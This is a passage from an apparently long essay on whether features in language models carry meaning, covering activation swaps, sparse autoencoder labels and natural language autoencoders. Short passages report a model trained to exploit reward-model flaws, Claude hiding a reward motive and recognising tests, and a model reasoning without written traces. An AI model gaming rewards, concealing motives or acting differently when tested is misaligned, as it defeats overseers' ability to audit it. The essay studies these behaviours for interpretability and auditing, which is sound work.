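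The swapped state may not be wrong, though, because an active concept need not be a claim about anything. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a piece of JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the readout. A separate probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, stayed close to its usual level, although it did respond to real Python code. Claude therefore had an active state for Python without apparently mistaking the code for Python. The readout also doesn't show how concepts are related, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight". The language experiment makes a better case for error, because the state leads to the false answer "French", but even there the claim about the passage comes from the state together with the question.

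### Success rates, controls and an independent test

The Spanish example is among the clearest results. The swaps worked less consistently in larger experiments.

| Experiment | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| 50 two-step questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% |
| The same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% |
| The same questions, Claude Opus 4.5 | 70% |
| 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers | 76 of 192 (40%) |
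| The same 16 kinds, with the swap at double strength | 101 of 192 (53%) |
| Only the questions about countries, at normal strength | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| Only the questions about numbers, at normal strength | 0 of 48 |

A typical two-step question is how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. For the questions about countries, a single replacement of "France" with "China" had to produce China's capital, language and continent.

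Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly active. This is partly because exchanging two small amounts, such as 0.5 units of one vector and 0.3 of the other, changes the activation very little. The failures on numbers may occur because Claude handles small numbers outside J-space, or because the vectors for number words don't match its way of representing them. In the second case, the lens has missed a representation that the model uses.

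A swap might also succeed because the vector for "ant" already contains some of the vector for "6". The swap would then push the model toward the answer without changing any intermediate step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly. They found that swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then computes its number of legs.

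The researchers also built vectors for intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied the same concept. They split each vector into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping the J-space components changed the answer as expected on 61 percent of 90 questions, although these components contained only about 10 to 15 percent of the vectors' variation. Swapping the remainders worked on 28 percent, which fell to 6 percent when they held the concept's J-space component fixed. Removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position barely changed performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, but the most extensive version of this intervention reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero.

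Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on interpreting language models, repeated some of the experiments with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, and averaged their lens over 25 prompts. Nanda describes the results in a collection of invited responses by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The tests on translation and spelling mistakes worked. Swapping the concept the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of the team's errors or because Qwen is a weaker model.

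The two-step questions matter most for the argument from success because they are supposed to show the model using a concept it never states. On Qwen, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that these questions were too easy. "France" and "Paris" may be so simply related that the model just adds something like "capital city" to a general Frenchness, without a real second step. He doesn't think this explains the results on Claude, where the two swaps took effect at different depths. He considers the overall evidence overwhelming that models store intermediate results in some such space. That seems reasonable as a claim that the space exists, but the evidence that a model reasons through the particular concepts the lens identifies still comes mainly from Claude.

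### From a causal role to a representation

Even if the swaps work exactly as they appear to, their success doesn't explain why a state with these effects counts as a representation. Two recent accounts offer explanations.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that features can do much of what human concepts do. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It responded to the bridge's name, descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", text in other languages and photographs. It reached its highest activity only for this bridge, which counts against reading it as a feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general. Beckmann and Queloz think that by treating all these inputs alike, the model connects them as different appearances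 of one thing, as a concept does for a person.

Beckmann and Queloz then raise the skeptical objection that any system that predicts complicated data efficiently will have internal variables that match whatever produced the data, so finding such a match doesn't show that the variable is *about* anything. They reply by appealing to what the feature does. When Templeton and colleagues held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the system uses the feature to produce its output.

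Steering a feature to ten times its maximum is weaker evidence of use than the language swap, because it takes the feature far outside its normal range. The result shows what the feature can make Claude do, but not how much Claude relies on it at ordinary levels. The swap exchanges amounts that are already present. Beckmann and Queloz also accept that concepts must allow for incorrect use. Without relying on steering here, they point out that other people can judge a model's use of a concept, and that training may give a feature the function of representing something. The first standard of correctness belongs to the people judging. The second depends on a theory of function such as Shea's, so the experiment alone doesn't establish it.

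Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* gives a definition that doesn't mention error. It proposes four conditions that are together enough for an internal state to represent something:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- The system can exploit this information.
- Exploiting it makes robust behavior related to the thing possible.
- The state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behavior.

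Someone who can only use a map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk isn't exploiting its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory where it was printed, but on this account it doesn't represent that ink, because a traveler's behavior has nothing to do with it.

Yetman asks for robust behavior instead of success. A traveler who always holds the map the wrong way round will keep getting lost, but is still using a map. This usefully corrects the argument from success, because consistent failure can be equally good evidence. Claude's answers after the swap were all wrong about the passage, but they are informative because they were wrong in the same way.

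Yetman argues partly by elimination. He thinks the main alternative, that language models answer questions by memorization and a kind of table look-up, fails in some important cases. The swap supports him, since a table that maps questions directly to answers has no intermediate state to swap.

The "Spanish" state plausibly meets all four conditions, so it is a representation on Yetman's account, but he leaves open whether models represent the wider world or only features of text. His conditions also allow a state to have several contents at once. Any amount of shared information satisfies the first condition, and behavior related to ferries is also related to boats, so the invented ferry unit would represent both if it drove such behavior. Yetman also drops Harding's requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent.

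### Whether a causal description is enough

Egan's view that content is only a gloss applies to the swaps too. Someone who knew all of Claude's weights could calculate, without mentioning French, that exchanging the two vectors would lead to "Bonjour" and "Franc".

Grzankowski discusses Dretske's example of a soprano who sings a word meaning "love" on a high note that shatters a glass. The word has a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if the sound had meant something else. Similarly, a feature's meaning may make no difference to its effects.

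Dretske answered that someone who asks why something happened may be asking for either of two causes. A thermostat turns on the boiler because the room cooled, which bent a metal strip and closed a circuit. Dretske called this the *triggering* cause. The *structuring* cause explains why the thermostat has a strip that closes the circuit when it bends. An engineer wired it this way because the strip's shape indicates the temperature, so this explanation, unlike the first, depends on what the shape indicates. In an animal, learning can take the engineer's place. Grzankowski thinks it can do so in a language model too, which would make a feature's content relevant to its effects without anyone assigning that content.

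If this is right, the swap experiments can't settle whether features have content, because they test the wrong kind of cause. They show what a state triggers in a finished model, but the structuring cause lies in training, when the later layers came to respond to the "Spanish" vector as they do. The accidental model, whose weights match a trained model's by chance, would also answer "Franc" after the swap, even though it has no structuring cause.

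An experiment on training comes closer. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior then improved in the same situations without the interruption, although they had not trained that behavior directly. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in J-space, and removing their vectors undid much of the improvement. The researchers had changed the model's history and traced the effects through particular internal states. They did not show that training keeps the "honest" state *because* it indicates honesty, but other training experiments could test claims of that kind.

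Defenders of content also reply that the causal description is too detailed to be a good explanation. Yetman borrows an example from Shea about a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder by many different routes. An account of its nerves and muscles would differ for each route, while "it knows where the feeder is" covers them all. Likewise, anyone who thinks Claude's state concerns the language of the passage can predict, without knowing the weights, that Claude will give "merci" as the word for "thank you" after the swap.

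This is a real advantage, but it may not require content. We could make the same guess if we described the state as one that usually accompanies French text and makes later layers answer as they would for French text. This description covers only what the state occurs with and what it does, so it doesn't imply that the state is *wrong* when the text is Spanish. Egan can accept all the swap results, because they fit both descriptions equally well.

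Grzankowski gives a case in which the choice of description seems to matter. Two models reject every Hispanic mortgage applicant. One responds to an irrelevant property that happens to coincide exactly with being Hispanic, while the other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. He thinks only the second model implements racism, though nobody should use either. The example shows why people want to know what a feature is about, but not that there is always a fact about this. Researchers could tell the two models apart only by testing cases in which the irrelevant property and ethnicity no longer coincide.

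### How interventions can mislead

This assumes that a successful intervention acts on a state the model ordinarily uses. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed that this assumption can be false. They studied *subspace patching*, in which a researcher copies only one direction of an activation from one run of a model into another.

A very small network illustrates the problem. It outputs the same number it takes in. To do this, it computes three internal numbers and adds twice the second to the third. The first has no effect on the output.

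| | First | Second | Third | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 3, after patching | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 |

The researcher patches the direction that mixes the first two numbers equally, copying its value from a run on input 7 into a run on input 3. The average of the two numbers is 3.5 in the first run and 1.5 in the second, so the patch adds 2 to each. The output, which is twice the second number plus the third, becomes 2 × 2 + 3, or 7, as it would if the researcher had found where the network stores its input. But the network normally uses only the third number, which the patch did not change. The first number carries the information but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero unless someone patches it.

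Makelov and colleagues found similar cases in real language models, including on the task of completing "John gave a bottle of milk to". In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion would also rule out some sensible explanations, and that the cases in real models resulted from how Makelov's team had trained and tested its directions. The reply doesn't affect the example above, which is simple arithmetic.

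J-lens swaps can have the same problem. The lens identifies directions by their effect on the output, so in this network its vector would be (0, 2, 1), which gives most of its weight to the second number, even though that number is normally zero. Changing the reading from 3 to 7 along this vector would add 1.6 to the second number and 0.8 to the third. The output would then be 7, but 3.2 of the 4-point increase would come through the second number. A successful swap therefore doesn't show that everything in the vector has a role in normal processing.

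Some evidence suggests that not all of Claude's results arise in this way. Nanda points out that Gurnee and colleagues got matching results on arithmetic with vectors calculated from average differences between ordinary activations. In the small network, such a vector would be proportional to (1, 0, 1), with a zero in the idle position. Nanda still warns that errors in a vector do more damage when researchers use it to intervene than when they only read it.

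A different problem affects *causal abstraction*, a method for testing whether a model implements a particular algorithm. The researcher proposes a mapping from the model's activations to the algorithm's variables, copies a variable's value from one run to another, and checks whether the model's output changes as the algorithm's would. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder, Hofmann and Pimentel, 2025) showed that this test is too easy to pass if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated, because under fairly mild assumptions some mapping will then match any neural network to any algorithm. On the task about John and the milk, the paper reports mappings that passed the test perfectly for language models with random weights, although these models could not do the task.

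This is Newman's objection applied to language models. Without limits on the mapping, a match tells us about the mapping and very little about the model. Researchers can require the mapping to be linear, but then their conclusion depends on an assumption about how models encode information. The swaps on Claude are less open to this objection because each uses two fixed vectors that Gurnee and colleagues had already calculated from general text, so nobody could adjust them to get the desired answers to the questions about Spanish. But the swaps also assume that concepts correspond to directions, and they may miss concepts that don't fit a single token or direction.

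### Bruner's three claims

The swap experiments don't refute Bruner's claim that information is indifferent to meaning, and if anything they support it. A swap's effect depends on which state the model is in and on what later layers do with that state, and Shannon's measure describes neither. The answers changed even though the language of the passage remained available elsewhere in the model, so measuring how much information the model carried about the language would not have revealed which state the answers depended on.

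Exchanging Claude's "Spanish" vector with its "French" vector changes its answer from pesetas to francs, which makes Bruner's claim that a computer's symbols have meaning only by arbitrary assignment look much weaker. Someone could rename the "Spanish" vector "inheritance tax" as easily as the hospital could relabel its code 01, but the new name wouldn't explain why the exchange has this effect. The vector's connections to the rest of the model rule out most labels, though not all, as the electronic gate example showed. They also don't establish that the vector has a standard of correctness of its own. A defender of Bruner can still say that people supply that standard when they judge "French" to be the wrong answer.

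These experiments do not test the claim that people make meaning together in a culture. Swapping activations can change which language Claude names, and perhaps which of two explanations it gives for why a man left a wedding. But the guests stop disagreeing when they accept the sister's explanation, and no change to an activation would count as their accepting it.

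## Whether feature labels give the model's content or the researcher's description

The "Spanish" vector in Claude is named after its token, but the units of a sparse autoencoder are at first identified only by number. To name one, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, gathers the passages that activated the unit most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. An autoencoder can have millions of units, so another language model usually reads the passages and writes the label.

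### How researchers test a label

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to score labels, called *fuzzing*. A language model receives the label and some passages with certain words marked, and has to identify the passages where the marked words are the ones that activate the unit. A score of 1 means it always rates the correctly marked passages higher than the others, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

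A high score shows that the label predicts when the unit fires, which is evidence of covariation but not yet of content.

Labels also tend to describe only the passages that activate a unit most strongly. Suppose the twenty strongest passages for a unit all concern ferries, while hundreds of weaker ones concern tugs, harbors and timetables. The label will be "ferries", although most of the unit's activity is on other subjects. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked for this by scoring labels on randomly chosen passages only. The scores were significantly lower than when the test included the strongest passages, but still better than those of the comparison methods.

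Chalmers has two further worries about the labels in Anthropic's 2024 study, which found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Claude did the labeling, so the study relied on Claude's judgment of what the passages were about. If Claude tends to confuse two things, it may not notice that one of its features responds to both. He also doubts that every label names a concept. One feature was active when the model was being sycophantic, but people can flatter someone without thinking about flattery, or even having a concept of it. "Sycophancy" might therefore describe what the model is doing rather than what the feature is about.

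### Splitting a feature

A label also depends on how many units the autoencoder has. Suppose a model's activation is (10, 2) for passages about ferries and (10, −2) for passages about tugs. An autoencoder with only one unit for boats reconstructs these activations best with the direction (1, 0). It reconstructs both as (10, 0), and the researcher labels the unit "boats".

With two units available, the autoencoder can give each kind of boat its own direction and reconstruct both activations exactly. The labels are now "ferries" and "tugs", and no unit for boats remains, even though the model has not changed. Researchers call this *feature splitting*.

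The autoencoder could instead have kept the "boats" unit and added others for the differences between boats. Rebuilding (10, 2) would then take an activity of 10 in the "boats" unit and 2 in a difference unit, or 12 in total. The separate ferry unit needs an activity of only √(10² + 2²), or about 10.2. Training penalizes total activity, so it favors splitting "boats" into separate units. The labels therefore partly reflect a penalty that the researcher chose.

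Label scores may not help to choose between the two descriptions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* found its features easy to interpret across a range of autoencoder sizes, including some with fewer features than the activations had dimensions. Heap and colleagues speculate that labels get easier to score as autoencoders grow, because each unit has less to cover. But a narrower unit can be easier to describe without being closer to the divisions the model uses.

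It is also risky to conclude that a model lacks a concept because no unit has that label. Chalmers notes that only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs seemed to have their own units in Anthropic's largest autoencoder, and that a larger autoencoder might have found units for more of them.

The choice of labels is still not arbitrary. In the example, ferries and tugs both have a large first number and differ in the second, whichever autoencoder a researcher uses. The researcher can choose a label better by finding out what later layers do with the two numbers. If they respond only to the first, "boats" describes what the model uses, even if a larger autoencoder splits the unit.

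### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether good labels depend on the model having learned anything. They used Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and made several random versions of each model. In one, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of about the same size as the originals. In another, they kept the trained token vectors and replaced the rest. They also used the models from before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on every version, sampled 100 units from each, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write and test the labels.

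In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. But the scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector.

An autoencoder may find a "ferry" unit in a random network, which has learned nothing about ferries, because the word enters the network as the same vector each time and the random layers preserve enough of that vector. The label "the word *ferry*" would be accurate for this unit. The unit carries natural information about the word, but on Shea's theory it represents nothing, because it has no history of learning or selection. An accurate label is therefore not enough to show that a feature has content.

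The trained and random networks did have different kinds of features. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity spread over tokens. A unit that fires only on "ferry" scores 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally across eight tokens scores 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. The result is therefore a bigger problem for labels that name single words than for labels like "broken promises", which cover many wordings. It is also a problem for average scores, which don't distinguish between the two kinds of label.

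Random networks do not always do so well. Earlier researchers whom Heap and colleagues cite found that label scores clearly distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Others found that autoencoders recovered much more of the structure of chess games from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing labels with those from a randomized network.

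### Natural language autoencoders

Even with a list of labeled units, someone still has to interpret the activation as a whole. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that uses three copies of a language model to turn the activation directly into a few short paragraphs of English.

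1. The *target* is the model under study. It reads a text, and the researcher takes one activation, *h*, from a layer about two thirds of the way through.
2. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researcher inserts *h* into the prompt where the vector for a token would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description, *z*.
3. The *reconstructor* is a copy of the target cut off at the layer that *h* came from. It reads only *z*, and produces a list of numbers, AR(*z*), that should match *h*.

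Training tries to reduce the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction:

L = E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by regression to predict the true activation. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes a description more likely if it led to a smaller reconstruction error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

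FVE = 1 − L / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose the average squared distance is 0.50 between activations and *h̄*, and 0.15 between activations and their reconstructions. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

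This method describes the whole activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of the activation led to a given description, so the method does not label features as users of sparse autoencoders do. The method does test a description in a new way, by checking whether another model can reconstruct the activation from the description.

### A measure that ignores meaning

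As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, the loss doesn't require the description to be readable or to have "any semantic relation" to what the activation contains. The verbalizer could write "umbrella seven" whenever the activation came from a passage about ferries, and the FVE would be just as high if the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase back into the right numbers.

Something like this apparently happened in early experiments, when some runs drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To prevent it, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries of text, which brought the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4 before reinforcement learning started. They also penalized the verbalizer for straying too far from its usual way of writing. They have not seen the problem since, but think it would probably return with enough further training.

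Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries from passages of text, without seeing any activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each passage. They say this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces biases they don't know about. The verbalizer thus learned from another model's guesses what a description of an activation should look like. At the end of training, its descriptions still have the style of the summaries, with short paragraphs under bold headings.

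The garbled runs are the closest experimental counterpart to Bruner's distinction between information and meaning. Two copies of a model got better at passing a signal between them as their words stopped making sense to anyone else. The measure of success could not detect this change, just as the hospital's computer cannot detect whether code 01 stands for a blood group or a diet. People had to step in to keep the messages meaningful, because the training loss did not ensure that they were.

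But the parallel is imperfect, because text that people can't read may still have meaning. The garbled text might have been a private code in which each odd phrase stood for an English sentence, and someone who knew the code could have translated it. The experiment separates successful transmission from language that people can read, which is not quite the same as separating information from meaning. The loss also differs from Shannon information because it measures the distance between two lists of numbers, though both measures ignore what the message is about.

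Bruner also thought that people make meaning by offering interpretations that others can challenge. The verbalizer and reconstructor don't do this, because the reconstructor cannot ask what a phrase meant and neither copy has a stake in the answer. When the method produces readable English, the words have meaning because of how people used them before the training began. That doesn't settle whether the *activation* has meaning, since a description can be meaningful even when the thing it describes, such as a rock, is not.

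### Whether the English does the work

A readable description could still contain a hidden code, perhaps in its punctuation or the order of its paragraphs. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the descriptions and measured how much the FVE fell. It fell only slightly when they paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French, and the drop did not grow during training. The reconstructor evidently relies on something that survives translation, probably the ordinary meanings of the words.

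Shortening the description to two or three sentences hurt reconstruction more, as did making it coherent by removing claims that contradicted one another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this, since both changes remove information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true of the same thing, so if removing them makes reconstruction worse, a description may work partly as a collection of hints, some of which are useful even when false.

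The researchers also tested whether editing a description could change the model's behavior. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude usually ended the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned rabbits. In the description, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then scaled the difference between the two and added it to Claude's own activation at the line break.

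When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common rhymes. The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier research had found rhyme planning.

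Perhaps the edit made Claude more likely to say "mouse" only because that word was in the new description. Another experiment avoids this problem. Claude's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The edit contained no odd number for Claude to copy. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the behavior was fragile and that they could not reproduce it with the public version of the model.

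These experiments are better evidence about the reconstructor than about the verbalizer. They show that the reconstructor can turn a difference between two English descriptions into a difference that has an effect inside Claude, but not that the original description was true. For example, the description in the rhyming experiment quoted "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which was nowhere in the text Claude had read. That line was in both versions of the description, so its effect would largely cancel out when the researchers took the difference.

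### True themes and false details

Errors like the white jacket are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the method on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 identify and check each claim the verbalizer made about the text. The verbalizer made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training even as reconstruction improved.

Claims about the theme of a text were right more often than claims about particular names or quotations. For example, a passage about Korean historical records led to a description that named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real set of Korean royal annals that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were related to the text in this way. True claims were also more likely to appear in the descriptions of several neighboring activations.

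Removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than removing a false one. Removing a false but related claim did more harm than removing an unrelated one. Both effects were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak guide to whether a particular claim is true. The pattern makes sense if naming the wrong Korean book still helps bring the reconstruction close to the right region of activation space.

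Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable record of what the model was thinking. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that the same kind of error could affect claims about the model's reasoning, where it would be harder to catch. It recommends reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings by other methods.

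In one case, the training data strongly supported the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never mentioned others. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer left in its original language, and then found such examples in the training data.

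### Concepts and whole propositions

The difference between themes and details is close to the one Chalmers draws between concepts and propositions. He thinks finding concepts in a model is not enough, and argues for what he calls *propositional interpretability*. To explain what a model does, we need to know which propositions it represents and what attitude it takes to each. For example, a model might represent that members of some group are often refused loans. It matters a great deal whether the model believes this, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or has it as a goal.

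Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term aim. A thought log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, then an 80 percent credence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move. A sparse autoencoder could supply a much less useful log, listing the features active at each moment. If that log listed Greg, Anna, Italy and France for one sentence, a reader could not tell whether the sentence placed Greg in Italy and Anna in France or the other way round.

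Chalmers discusses a method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that deals with this problem in simple cases. One probe detects names, another detects countries, and a third matches names to countries using a value that their activations share. Together they can produce a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy." But researchers have to decide in advance which kinds of things and relations to look for.

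It is unclear whether natural language autoencoders, which came more than a year after Chalmers's draft, remove that limit. They produce whole sentences on any subject, and the sentences can distinguish a belief from a goal, but an English sentence has this structure whether or not the activation does. The descriptions are most reliable about themes, which a list of concepts could also convey, and least reliable about who did what. The tests with paraphrases and French don't settle the question either, because changing the wording or the language preserves the topics as well as the propositions.

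A more direct test would change the proposition but keep the concepts. A researcher could replace "the king exiled the minister" with "the minister exiled the king" in a description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. If it gets much worse whenever the original was true of the passage, the activation probably encodes who exiled whom. If it hardly changes, the grammar may come from the verbalizer rather than the activation.

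### Knowledge that comes from the verbalizer

A verbalizer could add much more than grammar, because it is a language model with knowledge of its own. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether this happens in two earlier methods. *Patchscopes* inserts an activation into a language model with no special training, while *Latent Interpretation Tuning* (LIT) trains the model to answer questions about activations. They call information *privileged* if someone can get it by looking inside the target model but not by prompting it alone.

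In a typical question, the target had read a text naming a country, and the question asked which currency that country uses. Li and colleagues compared each method with a model that saw the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only model answered correctly 64 percent of the time on average, LIT also scored 64 percent, and Patchscopes scored 38 percent. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored 68 percent, higher than both methods. In another test, a separate model guessed the original text from the activations, and answers based on its guesses were about as good as LIT's on most of the questions. The activations might therefore have helped LIT only by revealing what the target had read.

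Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and taught these facts to either the target model or the verbalizer, to separate what each model knew. The table gives the range of accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Which model had learned the facts | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 15–33% | 18–47% |
| Only the verbalizer | 12–45% | 24–50% |

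A faithful method should do well in the first row and score zero in the last, where the target contains no relevant information. The results were nearly the reverse. Some of the correct answers in the last two rows may be guesses, since each question there had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes had many tries at each. But guessing does not explain the zeros in the first row, where the target did contain the facts.

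Li and colleagues did not test natural language autoencoders. Training these autoencoders encourages the verbalizer to depend on the activation, because a description that ignored it would lead to a poor reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also suggest that a verbalizer is less able to draw new conclusions from one activation than from the whole text.

Even so, good reconstruction doesn't prove that a description is about the target's inner workings. The reconstructor begins as a copy of the same layers that computed the activation, so if the description repeats enough of the original text, the reconstructor can process that text again and produce a similar activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sometimes found whole sentences of the text copied into the descriptions. The verbalizer can't always copy the whole text, because its descriptions are under 500 tokens and the texts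 were often longer, but a good summary might allow the reconstructor to do almost as well.

Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that rated its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An automated auditor then tried to find out why the model behaved so strangely. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 percent with other interpretability tools. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes mentioned the flaws even when the prompt had nothing to do with them, so they went beyond the input text.

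But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the model under investigation and had learned about the flaws too, so its descriptions of them might have come from the activation or from its own weights. The source matters for the claim that a particular activation represents the flaws, though it matters little to an auditor, who learns the secret either way. The control that Li and colleagues used could help here. Researchers could train the verbalizer on facts that the target never learned and see whether those facts appear in its descriptions.

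The same doubt applies to evidence that Claude privately recognizes tests. The descriptions suggested this on 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions became rarer or stayed about as common when they rewrote test questions to be more realistic, and became more frequent when they steered Claude toward thinking it was being tested. The steering result is more convincing because steering changed the activations directly, whereas more realistic questions could have made a test harder to recognize for the verbalizer as well as for Claude.

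Anthropic used natural language autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey says it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly because written reasoning may reveal less in the future.

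### Distinctions that no human concept fits

All these methods describe features in human words. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue that models may also use *xeno-representations*, distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. If so, even the best available label could be wrong.

Identifying a representation is different from interpreting it. Researchers might be able to locate a feature, predict when it will be active and show what changing it does, all without being able to say what it represents. A hypothetical feature might respond to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch in a computer program that alters the result. The label "broken expectations" roughly covers these cases, but the model may be using something more exact.

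Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility with an argument from set theory. Any set of a model's internal states counts as a possible property of those states. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many such sets but only countably many descriptions, because each description is a finite string of symbols. Some properties must therefore have no description. Real computers have finitely many states, but *N* states still have 2^N possible properties. For 300 states, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

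This argument is sound but shows very little about language models. It applies equally to the states of a human brain or a glass of water, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of these properties are arbitrary groupings that a model never uses. We would need evidence from trained models to know whether they use any properties that people can't describe, and the examples Pierucci and colleagues give are imagined.

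A better argument that labels give the researcher's description is that the search methods mostly find familiar concepts, even in a model that has many others. A probe needs examples that someone has already labeled, and researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how many of its units they can name. J-space has the same limit because its vectors correspond to tokens. A natural language autoencoder can use any sentence, but it leaves 20 to 40 percent of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance could be impossible to put into words, or all of it could be due to imperfect training.

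People can also learn new concepts. English has no everyday word for what edges and shadows have in common, yet the readers in Egan's story could understand "edgedow" once the textbook explained it. A feature without a label may need only a longer description or a new word. Chalmers allows that a thought log might need new notation for propositions that no existing language expresses. To show that a distinction is beyond human concepts rather than just unfamiliar, researchers would have to rule out that people could learn it, and it is hard to see how they could do that.

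Pierucci and colleagues suggest looking for features that have stable effects but whose labels change from one method to another. Such a feature might represent something people can't express, or it might represent nothing and only pass activity from one part of the model to another, much as a rifle's firing pin passes on force. Under their definition, it would count as a representation if it reliably tracked some regularity and affected the model's computation, but the definition has no condition for error. Nobody can identify a case where the feature is wrong unless they can say what it is supposed to distinguish.

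## Whether a feature is about the world, about text or about nothing definite

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports a Golden Gate Bridge feature. Its label is obvious, but people who agree that the feature has something to do with the bridge can still disagree about whether it is about the bridge, about text that mentions the bridge, or about nothing definite.

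### What the feature responded to

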